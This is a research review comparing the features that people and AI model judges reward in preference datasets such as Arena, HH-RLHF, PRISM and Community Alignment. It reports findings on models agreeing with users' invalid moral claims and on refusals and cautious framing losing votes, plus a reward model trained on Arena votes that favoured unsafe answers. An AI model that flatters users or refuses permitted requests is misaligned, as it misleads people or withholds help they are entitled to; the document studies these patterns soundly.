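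### How far people agree with one another

Agreement between experts can also help separate noise from unmeasured standards. Two experts should agree with each other at least as often as two crowd workers do if they share standards that the 40 features miss, and less often if they are merely noisier. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of pairs on a five-point scale, where preferring the same answer by a different margin can count as a disagreement. This rate would need to be compared with the same rate for crowd workers. Having the same experts label some pairs twice would also help, since careless judges would contradict themselves and judges with complex standards would not.

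*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 across all annotators, using a version that penalises opposite verdicts more than near misses. In about 39% of pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these splits reflect taste. They read a sample of split pairs and judged that verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements, formatting to 20%, and errors or broken output to only 14%. A pair could have several causes. However, they inferred these causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. Nearly every MultiPref pair differs in verbosity, so it is an easy explanation to give for a disagreement.

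If tastes do differ, pooling roughly 200 people understates how strong each person's preferences are, as it would for Arena's voters. Suppose three quarters of annotators favour verbose answers with a strength of 0.6, and the rest favour concise ones equally strongly. The pooled strength is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30, about the same as the experts' figure, even though every annotator has a stronger preference about length than GPT-4-Turbo's 0.38. The ratios in the table could also vary because annotators are more divided over formality than over length. Estimating strengths separately for each person would help to settle this, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found enough data to do so, with 80 annotators who each gave at least 60 labels.

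A model judge's labels do not show which pairs divide people. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge the option of a tie, it still named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people were split, compared with 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

*Whose Gold?* found that experts and crowd workers often disagreed about which of two answers was better, but ranked MultiPref's six chatbots in the same order. With so few chatbots, a ranking can stay the same even when many of the labels differ.

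### When features come together

Strength measures one feature at a time and, unlike Li and colleagues' regression, does not hold the others equal. Verbosity's strength therefore includes the effects of any features that tend to accompany it. Suppose a judge's choices depend only on formatting, it picks the better-formatted answer 75% of the time, and the better-formatted answer is also the more verbose one in 90% of pairs. The judge will then pick the more verbose answer in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of pairs, the same as GPT-4-Turbo.

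Formatting can't explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's apparent preference for verbosity, because the answers differed in formatting in only about half the pairs. If a judge chose on formatting alone, its strength for verbosity could be no higher than its strength for formatting, even if the better-formatted answer were always the more verbose one. GPT-4-Turbo's strength is 0.29 for formatting and 0.38 for verbosity, so at least 0.09 of its strength for verbosity must come from something else, possibly length itself or the examples and extra information that longer answers contain.

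The five rows of the strengths table are also not independent findings, because the features overlap. Verbosity and conciseness are nearly the same measurement with opposite signs, and bold text is often part of structured formatting. The random-reversal test still works, because noise shrinks overlapping features equally. But it cannot show whether GPT-4-Turbo's choices depend on formal language itself or on something that usually accompanies it.

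In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found that 77% of preferences went to the answer stored second. When they recalculated chance agreement from how often people and Gemini each picked the second answer, the strength of conciseness for all human labels combined shrank from −0.29 to −0.06. They reject this correction because Gemini saw the answers in random order and so could not have favoured a stored position. That is a good reason to keep chance at 50%, but the size of the change implies that the second answer was usually both less concise and preferred. Perhaps stronger chatbots more often came second, or people saw the answers in that order and tended to pick the second. Either would make length look more attractive than it is. A regression that included each answer's position and the chatbot that wrote it could separate these influences from length.

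## Language models as writers and as judges

Arena and MultiPref show which answers people and language models prefer. But models also write answers, and the features a model favours when writing could differ from those it rewards when judging. *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in eight models, using its PROFILE method. Each model picked the better of two existing answers, and also wrote five answers to the same prompt, aiming for a different score from 1 to 5 with each. If a model's answers aimed at a score of 5 are consistently longer than those aimed at 1, PROFILE treats this as a preference for length.

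PROFILE builds on *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023), which studied only human preferences. *DecipherPref* used 5,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries from a dataset OpenAI had released. GPT-4 split each summary into single facts, checked them against the post, and assessed whether the summary matched the post's style and purpose. The team then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to compare features rather than whole summaries. When people preferred one summary to another, each of its features counted as beating each feature of the other, excluding features the two shared.

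The strongest feature was matching the post's intent, for example by asking for advice if the post did. Being in the longest quarter of summaries ranked only eighth, though people clearly disliked very short ones. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people on 72.8% of the pairs. Agreement was 61% when the human labeller thought one summary was only "possibly" better and 81% when the labeller was sure.

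### Three sources of human labels

Oh and colleagues used three existing datasets and removed pairs on which the human judgements tied. The first contains OpenAI's human ratings of summaries of Reddit posts. The second, WebGPT, covers answers that draw on documents. People compared two model-written answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum for accuracy and usefulness. The third, SHP-2, contains votes on Reddit replies, and they used its pairs from a forum about academic life.

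*Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) describes the original SHP dataset as 385,000 pairs of replies in 18 domains, such as cooking and legal advice. A reply's score rises with each upvote and falls with each downvote. Early replies have more time to collect votes, so SHP includes a pair only if the later reply has the higher score. This stops early replies from winning through exposure alone, but it also means the later reply always wins. If long replies tend to arrive late, voters will seem to prefer length even if they ignore it. Voters also may not have read both replies.

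Five of the eight models agreed with the Reddit votes on 84.4% to 84.6% of pairs, including three that agreed with the summary labels only about half the time. Such similar figures could come from a shared position bias, and Oh and colleagues don't describe testing for this by swapping the order within each pair. On another sample of Reddit votes, a model judge from 2025 disagreed with the voters on most pairs.

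### From choices to a ranked list

PROFILE gives each feature a factor score, which works much like the strength measure applied to MultiPref:

factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of concordant pairs, in which the preferred answer has more of the feature, D is the number of discordant pairs, in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. If people prefer the longer summary in 63 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 37, length scores 0.26, nearly the same as in the real summary data. When a language model is the writer, the "preferred" answer is the one it wrote while aiming for more points.

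| Feature of the summary | People | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the post's intent | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.142 |
| Matches its formality | 0.594 | 0.770 | 0.169 |
| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.362 | 0.844 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Words not in the post | −0.167 | −0.213 | 0.508 |

GPT-4o's judgements of summaries closely resemble people's. When it writes the summaries itself, though, the higher-scoring one is longer in about 99% of pairs. People also favour longer summaries, but much less strongly. GPT-4o's writing also shows the opposite preference about words that don't appear in the post from the one shown by both people's choices and its own judgements.

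GPT-4o also annotated most of the features, including intent and formality, so this study has the same circularity as Li and colleagues' study. The circularity is unlikely to explain the high score for formality, because Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.677) and LLaMA 3.1 70B (0.722) also scored higher than people, and neither annotated anything. The intent scores are harder to interpret, because the appendix prints the same prompt for intent as for off-topic facts, presumably by mistake.

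Oh and colleagues compared whole lists by ranking the features by score and calculating Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of feature pairs in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The ten features for summaries form 45 pairs. GPT-4o's ranking as a judge has 41 pairs in the human order and four reversed, a correlation of 0.822. Its ranking as a writer has 26 in the human order and 19 reversed, a correlation of 0.156.

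| Model, on summaries | Correlation as writer | Correlation as judge | Agreement with people as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.289 | 0.778 | 72.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 | 70.5% |
| Tulu 2.5, 70B reward model | 0.111 | 0.644 | 52.0% |
| Tulu 2.5, 13B reward model | −0.156 | 0.511 | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.200 | 0.244 | 52.6% |

Correlations between short lists are imprecise. Two unrelated lists of ten would often have a correlation as large as 0.25, positive or negative, by chance, so none of the writers' correlations is clearly different from zero.

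Mixtral and the Tulu model with the smaller reward model each agree with people about 52% of the time, but their rank correlations as judges are 0.244 and 0.511, respectively. This pair is weak evidence for Oh and colleagues' argument that feature rankings show differences that agreement rates miss, though the argument may be true in general. Both judges' factor scores all lie between −0.08 and 0.15, so small changes could reorder either list. The difference between the two correlations amounts to six feature pairs out of 45.

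### How the treatment of ties widens the gap

Part of the gap between judging and writing comes from how the 2024 preprint *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* counts ties. It leaves out pairs that are equal on a feature when scoring judges but keeps them as ties when scoring writers, which increases the denominator and pulls the writers' scores towards zero.

Such ties are common for intent, because a summary either matches it or doesn't. Five summaries form ten pairs, and at most six of those pairs can differ on a yes-or-no feature, when three summaries have it and two don't. A writer can therefore score at most 0.6 on intent but up to 1 on length, and one that matched the intent in all five summaries would score zero on intent.

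The effect is easiest to see in the Reddit questions. People cared most about whether a reply addressed the question, which is another yes-or-no feature. GPT-4o's writing scored 0.552 on it, close to the maximum for such a feature, but it ranked only fifth on GPT-4o's list, far behind length at 0.964. If it ranked first, GPT-4o's rank correlation as a writer would rise from 0.56 to 0.78, compared with 0.94 as a judge.

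For summaries, leaving out intent and formality (which has only three levels) raises GPT-4o's correlation as a writer from 0.16 to 0.43 and slightly lowers its correlation as a judge, from 0.82 to 0.79. The gap shrinks by almost half but remains substantial. Ties don't undermine the result for new words either, because they can shrink a factor score but cannot change its sign.

However, GPT-4o judged summaries from OpenAI's 2020 dataset, not the ones it wrote itself. New words in the older summaries may more often have been mistakes, while GPT-4o may have used them to paraphrase accurately. Its preferences as a writer and as a judge would be easier to compare if it also judged its own five summaries.

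The gap also varies by task and model. On the document-based questions, Mixtral's correlation was 0.778 as a writer and −0.200 as a judge, the reverse of the usual pattern. But its scores as a judge were all between −0.05 and 0.07, so their order means little.

### Does a 5-point answer have to be long?

The writing test may itself encourage length. The model has to write all five summaries at once and make them visibly different, and leaving things out is an easy way to make a summary weaker. For a post by a woman who had scabies and whose roommate refused treatment, GPT-4o's 1-point summary has 32 words and covers the infection, the refusal and her idea of asking him to leave. Its 5-point summary has about 80 words and adds details such as everyone's age. The short summary is still a good one, so GPT-4o seems to have treated the scale partly as a measure of detail.

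GPT-4o made its higher-scoring answers longer on both tasks, even though the prompts called for brevity. The prompt for summaries describes a good one as "a shorter piece of text", and the prompt for Reddit questions asks for a "concise and efficient answer". GPT-4o could be following a learned association between length and quality, or it could just be using length as a convenient way to produce five different grades.

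In the first of two checks, Oh and colleagues asked three models for ordinary answers, without mentioning scores, and compared the features of these answers with those of the graded ones. On all three tasks, the ordinary answers were most similar to the 5-point ones. For GPT-4o's summaries, similarity rose from 0.79 for the 1-point version to 0.90 for the 5-point version. For the Tulu model with the larger reward model, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. The check suggests that GPT-4o normally writes much as it does when asked for a 5-point answer, but it isn't evidence that the changes from 1 to 5 points measure how strongly the model prefers each feature.

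In the second check, on 100 posts, LLaMA and Mixtral assigned higher log-probabilities to summaries with higher target scores, with correlations of 0.975 and 0.82. Length complicates this result too. The formula in the paper adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, which normally makes longer texts less probable, while averaging per word can favour longer texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that very short texts can look unpredictable just because the first few words of a text are hard for a model to predict. Unless the summaries are of equal length, the correlation cannot show that anything other than length led the models to assign higher log-probabilities to their 5-point summaries.

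Human raters mostly agreed with the models about which of the models' own summaries were better. For each of six models, crowd workers compared 90 pairs of its graded summaries, with three people judging each pair. The majority preferred GPT-4o's higher-scoring summary in 72% of pairs and LLaMA's in 76%, even though LLaMA's rank correlation as a writer was only 0.111. One exception was a post about an unpaid gas bill, for which people preferred GPT-4o's 61-word, 3-point summary to its 93-word, 5-point one, which mentioned that the poster was new to Reddit. Oh and colleagues argue that overall votes can hide a disagreement about length. The longer summaries may also have usually contained information people wanted.

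### Where the difference might come from

In the preprint, Oh and colleagues examined whether the problem came from the reward models used to train the two Tulu chatbots. The reward models' rankings of features were closer to people's than the chatbots' rankings were, either as writers or as judges, and the larger reward model came closer than the smaller one. The team concludes that the misalignment does not originate in the reward models. But a reward model can rank the features correctly and still reward length to some extent. Adding words is easier than improving the content, so even a small reward for length could lead a chatbot to write longer answers during training.

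The team also tried to correct two weaker judges by telling them about a feature they overvalued. When told that coherence was not the main criterion, the Tulu model with the smaller reward model agreed with people on 57.8% of 200 pairs, up from 52.9%. Mixtral had favoured off-topic facts, and its agreement rose from 65.1% to 66.4% when it was reminded that a summary should capture the main focus. These gains are about ten pairs for Tulu and three for Mixtral. The preprint does not explain why Mixtral's starting figure is well above the 52.6% in the main results.

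Feedback from a judge had a clearer effect on writing. Three models each wrote two summaries of each of 100 posts. GPT-4o chose the better summary and explained why, and the model then revised it. The team measured which features increased in the revisions and compared them with people's preferences. With feedback, the rank correlations were 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.20 for LLaMA and 0.16 for Tulu. Without feedback, they ranged from −0.07 to −0.42. The feedback evidently changed what the models revised, but the team did not ask people whether the revised summaries were better.

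### Training a writer on its own verdicts

If models judge more like people than they write like people, a model's verdicts might help to train its writing. Oh and colleagues tried this with the Tulu model that had the larger reward model. The model wrote summaries for each score from 1 to 5, compared them in pairs, and reordered them by how often they won. The team then trained it on 4,000 of these reordered sets. As a writer, its rank correlation with people rose from 0.111 to 0.156. The team calls this a significant improvement, but the number of feature pairs in the human order rose only from 25 to 26. Training on summaries that people preferred lowered the correlation to −0.111, with 20 pairs in the human order.

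Other researchers have trained models to be more consistent across the two roles, mainly by comparing the probability a model gives an answer with its confidence that the answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) reports that training the judge to match the writer's ranking of answers narrowed this gap by 31.8% on average and worked better than training the writer to match the judge. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) instead trains the writer on the judge's preferences. It also adjusts for how common an answer's wording is, and removing this adjustment made both consistency and writing performance worse. Consistency alone does not bring a model closer to human preferences, because the model can make the same mistake in both roles.

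The inconsistency does not seem mainly random. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated 200 tests of whether a model's two roles agreed, running each five times with the same settings. On average, 92% of a test's runs gave its most common outcome.

### Better judges are often better writers

A model may write answers that differ from those it prefers as a judge, but the best judges could still be the best writers. This could be true even if, for example, every model wrote longer answers than it would choose as a judge. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a fixed competitor's, and again by how well their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of more technical prompts.

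These correlations depend on which cases the team kept. It dropped 58% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51% of the Arena-Hard ones because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was swapped. With those cases included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. Both rankings also relied on GPT-4o's verdicts, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. But when Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 23 models only by how well they judged, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with Arena's ranking from human votes, depending on whether GPT-4o's or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts were treated as correct.

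When a task has checkable answers, researchers can measure how accurately a model judges without treating another judge as the standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models which solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. Knowing the right answer helps a model with both solving and judging, but a preference for long or formal writing in one role need not carry over to the other.

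Nik Khah and Bahreini tracked one such taste, for predictable writing, through training. They had models from each training stage of two small families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories and judge which of two stories by the other family was better. Training made the stories more predictable. Surprise, measured by how well the other family's untrained model could guess each next word, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the most different pairs.

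The judges' preferences for length changed more, but in different directions. When asked for the better story, Zephyr favoured longer stories more strongly after training, while OLMo-2 favoured shorter ones more strongly. But when asked which story was "more creative", OLMo-2 favoured longer stories, and did so more strongly after training. A length limit cut some stories off mid-sentence, so unfinished endings may partly explain these figures.

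## What human votes reward in seven datasets

The comparisons on Arena votes, MultiPref and summaries relied mainly on features that researchers had listed in advance, so they could have missed a preference nobody thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derived the features from the answers instead. They applied their method to seven datasets but concentrated on five that people had labelled: Reddit votes, Chatbot Arena (in newer and larger releases than Li and colleagues used), HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 training mixture.

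The team first removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions. Correctness might decide most of those votes, and the method is unlikely to detect it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much people care about errors, where Li and colleagues found the clearest difference between people and GPT-4-Turbo.

### From two answers to a few features

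The method has five steps, and the votes come in only at the last.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's removes much of what the two have in common, such as their topic.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-describes this difference using 32 features. It keeps about four of them per pair and sets the rest to zero. It learns by trying to rebuild the original difference from the few it has kept, so each feature has to capture a way in which answers often differ. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
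3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes in a few words what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis".
4. GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The team correlates these marks with the autoencoder's values and drops any feature without a statistically significant correlation.
5. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the votes, with length held constant.

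On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed the check in step 4. The average correlation across all 32 was 0.33, so a short description captures only part of what a feature responds to. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a description.

The regression in step 5 takes one feature at a time:

log-odds that A wins = α + β × (feature) + γ × (difference in word count)

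The team converts β into the difference in win rate between an answer that has more of the feature and one that has less. On Arena, the difference for refusing a request is −31 percentage points. Since the order of the answers is random, an answer that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time, and an equally long rival that doesn't refuse wins about 65.5%.

The other features are not held constant, so some of the 31 points may be due to something that accompanies refusals. For example, refusals rarely contain headings or lists, and Arena voters like both. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any feature causes people's choices. Even without causation, a reward model can still learn from the correlation.

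To see how much of people's choices the features explain, the team predicted votes from all of a dataset's features together and measured the AUC. This is the chance that a predictor scores answer A higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the five main datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. The two were close on Arena (0.700 and 0.716) but far apart on HH-RLHF (0.587 and 0.789). Most of the HH-RLHF gap was already present before the autoencoder was applied. A predictor using all 1,536 numbers in the answers' embeddings reached only 0.647, which means the embeddings miss much of what those annotators responded to.

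Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. The team took 5,000 of these explanations and asked GPT-5 whether each one mentioned any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% when the team substituted four inactive features. The active features therefore seem to describe differences that people notice. But the test did not account for direction. For example, an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test therefore can't show whether the regression gets the sign of a preference right.

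### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference about a feature is measurable if the paired answers differ in that feature, and it is expressed if people's votes then favour answers with more or less of it. For example, if both answers to every prompt are secular, the votes cannot show whether people would have preferred a religious answer.

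PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this depends on who writes the answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. We can therefore learn little about length from PRISM, and the limit probably also explains why its answers so rarely differ in bold or italic text.

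Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. As in PRISM, annotators were told to start conversations about their values, but one model wrote all the answers and was prompted to give several that represented "diverse values". Based on the features the autoencoder found, PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether travel advice recommends luxury or budget options.

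Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had chosen this way of writing answers after surveying 15,000 people in the same five countries. The survey offered answers that leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or "survival" (economic and physical security), two divisions known from the World Values Survey. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. On average, four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%.

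The team then tested what models can learn from such answers. They kept PRISM's prompts and answers but replaced the human ratings with the verdicts of a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one kind of value, and fine-tuned models on the result. These models expressed that value more than the originals did only about half the time, which is chance level. When the team used the same prompts with deliberately varied answers, the figure rose to roughly 70–90%, so better labels could not have made up for the similarity of PRISM's answers.

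A model judge could match people on all the features that vary in a dataset and still disagree with them about values that never appear in it. This limits every comparison between people and model judges. The problem is worse when, as is usual, the answers come from models that respond in similar ways.

The choice of answers can also create misleading preferences. In Community Alignment, answers that mention sustainability have a win-rate difference of −34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the question. Someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit, for instance, was told to rent one or buy second-hand for the sake of the environment. The dataset's design may add to the effect. In the first round of each conversation, three of the four answers came from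 the request for diverse values, and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. If annotators often preferred the ordinary answer, any value that distinguished the other three would look unpopular.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Across the datasets, people favour answers that address the request directly, and they favour structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset. The table gives some of the larger win-rate differences, in percentage points.

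| Dataset | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14); expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14); asserting definite opinions (−8) |
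| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Long explanation or personal anecdote (+29) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the rows do not measure the same features. To compare the datasets directly, the team wrote 12 descriptions and had GPT-5 mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but was the most strongly disfavoured of the 12 in PRISM. Reddit voters liked a critical stance that stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

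The conflict over refusals is the most important for safety, but it reflects more than a difference in taste. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built HH-RLHF by giving crowd workers two separate tasks. In one, they sought help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful answer, and the dataset counts the other answer as preferred.

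Arena visitors who type a harmful request tend to choose the answer that complies, so they often pick the same answer as the workers in Anthropic's second task. The datasets give that answer opposite labels because the visitors were choosing the answer they wanted, while the workers were choosing the one they thought more harmful. On ordinary requests, HH-RLHF's workers disliked evasive answers too.

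HH-RLHF also reflects the judgement of fairly few people. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for about 169,000 comparisons. At an early stage, about 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 pairs.

The preference for answers that agree with the user also varies between datasets. Li and colleagues' measure of it could not separate flattery from doing what the user asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two by having Gemini 3 Flash Preview identify the claims in each prompt, assess their validity, and then rate every answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. In a check on 299 answers, Gemini's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the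 judgement of most human raters 92% of the time.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and they depend on both what people prefer and how often the two answers differ in agreeableness. Among pairs where they do differ, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF's gap is therefore larger than Arena's entirely because more of its pairs differ. Community Alignment's annotators seem less drawn to agreement, though the difference is smaller than the overall gaps suggest. These figures are not adjusted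 for length.

The last row is more troubling. When Arena users made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, they clearly tended to prefer the answer that went along with it, while Community Alignment's annotators did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, because an Arena voter picks a personal favourite, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more deliberately. Arena voters also wrote the claims themselves, whereas many of the opening prompts in Community Alignment came from the researchers, and people find it easier to see someone else corrected. The same person might well vote differently in the two settings, so there is no single human preference to compare a model judge against.

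Developers often combine several of these datasets to train one chatbot. Where the labels conflict, the reward model is trained on contradictory preferences about similar answers. Depending on the mixture, these preferences may cancel out, or those in the larger dataset may dominate.

### Reversing 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues also tested whether Arena's votes against refusals affect a model trained on them. They ranked the pairs of answers by how strongly each pair showed the refusal feature. In the top-ranked pairs, one answer declined a harmful request and the other complied, and voters had overwhelmingly chosen the one that complied. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a small reward model on the altered data, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

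When trained on the original votes, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. Random guessing would give 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 votes raised its accuracy to 46.2%. On the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, accuracy stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two Arena releases contained about 240,000 conversations before filtering, so changing a small share of the votes had a large effect on safety accuracy.

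This is stronger evidence than the regression because the team changed the labels and observed the result. However, the evidence covers only the reward model, which they did not use to train a chatbot. Even the corrected model was wrong on more than half of the safety questions. The new labels are also no better as a record of what voters wanted, since they replace the voters' choice with a developer's policy.

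The same votes affect Arena's ranking of chatbots. When the team reversed the 1,000 labels and recalculated the scores, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Arena's scale, a chatbot with a 112-point lead over another wins 66% of their contests. A model judge that doesn't penalize refusals would therefore disagree with Arena's ranking even if its other preferences matched the voters'.

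### Lists, paragraphs and individual taste

Community Alignment also records who made each choice, and the median annotator made 67. This allowed Movva and colleagues to estimate a separate weight for each person. They assumed that the weights on a feature follow a normal distribution around the average for the dataset:

β for annotator a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

A large τ means that people differ widely. The largest τ was 0.42, for paragraphs as opposed to bulleted lists, and no other feature exceeded 0.22. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, so most people preferred lists. Because the spread was so wide, the team estimates that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The preference also varied with age, education and gender.

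A model judge that always favoured lists would agree with the majority but be consistently wrong for nearly a fifth of these people. The estimates cover only English conversations, because the team removed the other languages, which make up 66% of Community Alignment. The share of people who prefer paragraphs could be different among speakers of those languages.

Such estimates assume that each person has a fairly steady preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often lack one on questions about values. Survey research has long shown that people will answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PRISM and a set of harm ratings and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so averaging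 would not cancel them out. Excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The preference for lists or paragraphs seems steadier than that. Movva and colleagues estimated it for each frequent annotator from at most 16 conversations, then predicted that person's choices in the rest. Adjusting this one feature for each annotator raised the AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it would not have appeared if people's taste in formatting changed at random between conversations.

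## Three recent model judges compared with people, without preset features

Wedgwood and colleagues studied model judges with nearly the same method that Movva and colleagues had used on human votes alone. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs that people had already labelled, then compared how people and judges responded to each feature. Newer models, such as the GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tested in *DSArena*, have since replaced these judges.

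### One set of features for three datasets

The pairs came from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. The team kept only the first exchange of each English conversation and, like Movva and colleagues, removed prompts with an objectively correct answer.

Movva and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset. Wedgwood and colleagues trained one for all three datasets because a model judge, unlike the annotators, stays the same across them. Pooling the datasets provides more pairs for learning each feature and gives each feature the same definition in every dataset.

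However, the human figures now average over groups with different tastes. Arena voters like an informal tone and PRISM's participants dislike it, so a pooled figure describes neither group. Suppose people favour a feature by 10 points in one dataset and disfavour it by 10 in another, while a judge favours it by 2 in both. If two thirds of the relevant pairs come from the first dataset, people favour the feature by about 3 points overall, much like the judge, but if two thirds come from the second, they disfavour it by about 3 points and the judge seems to have the opposite taste. The paper does not report how many pairs came from each dataset. People and judges labelled the same pairs, so the gaps between them are real for this mixture, but another mixture could produce different gaps.

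### How much of a judge's preference fits into words

The team compared five ways of turning the answers' embeddings into 32 features. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the paired answers differ most, and each direction usually mixes several qualities. The sparse autoencoder has the same design as Movva and colleagues'. A third method trains a larger autoencoder and keeps the 32 features that best predict a judge's verdicts. The two supervised methods train a small neural network to predict the verdicts, then extract features from one of its inner layers.

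GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading five examples, and GPT-5 mini applied the description to 100 other pairs. A feature counted as describable if GPT-5 mini's choices matched the feature's values significantly better than chance. The table also gives the AUC for predicting each judge's verdicts from all 32 features together, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Describable features | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini |
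|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, best 32 | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised, sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The sparse autoencoder gave far more describable features than principal components and predicted the verdicts almost as well. Movva and colleagues found a similar contrast on human data, with an average of 19.6 describable features from the autoencoder and 4.9 from principal components. The supervised features predicted much better, but few of them could be described.

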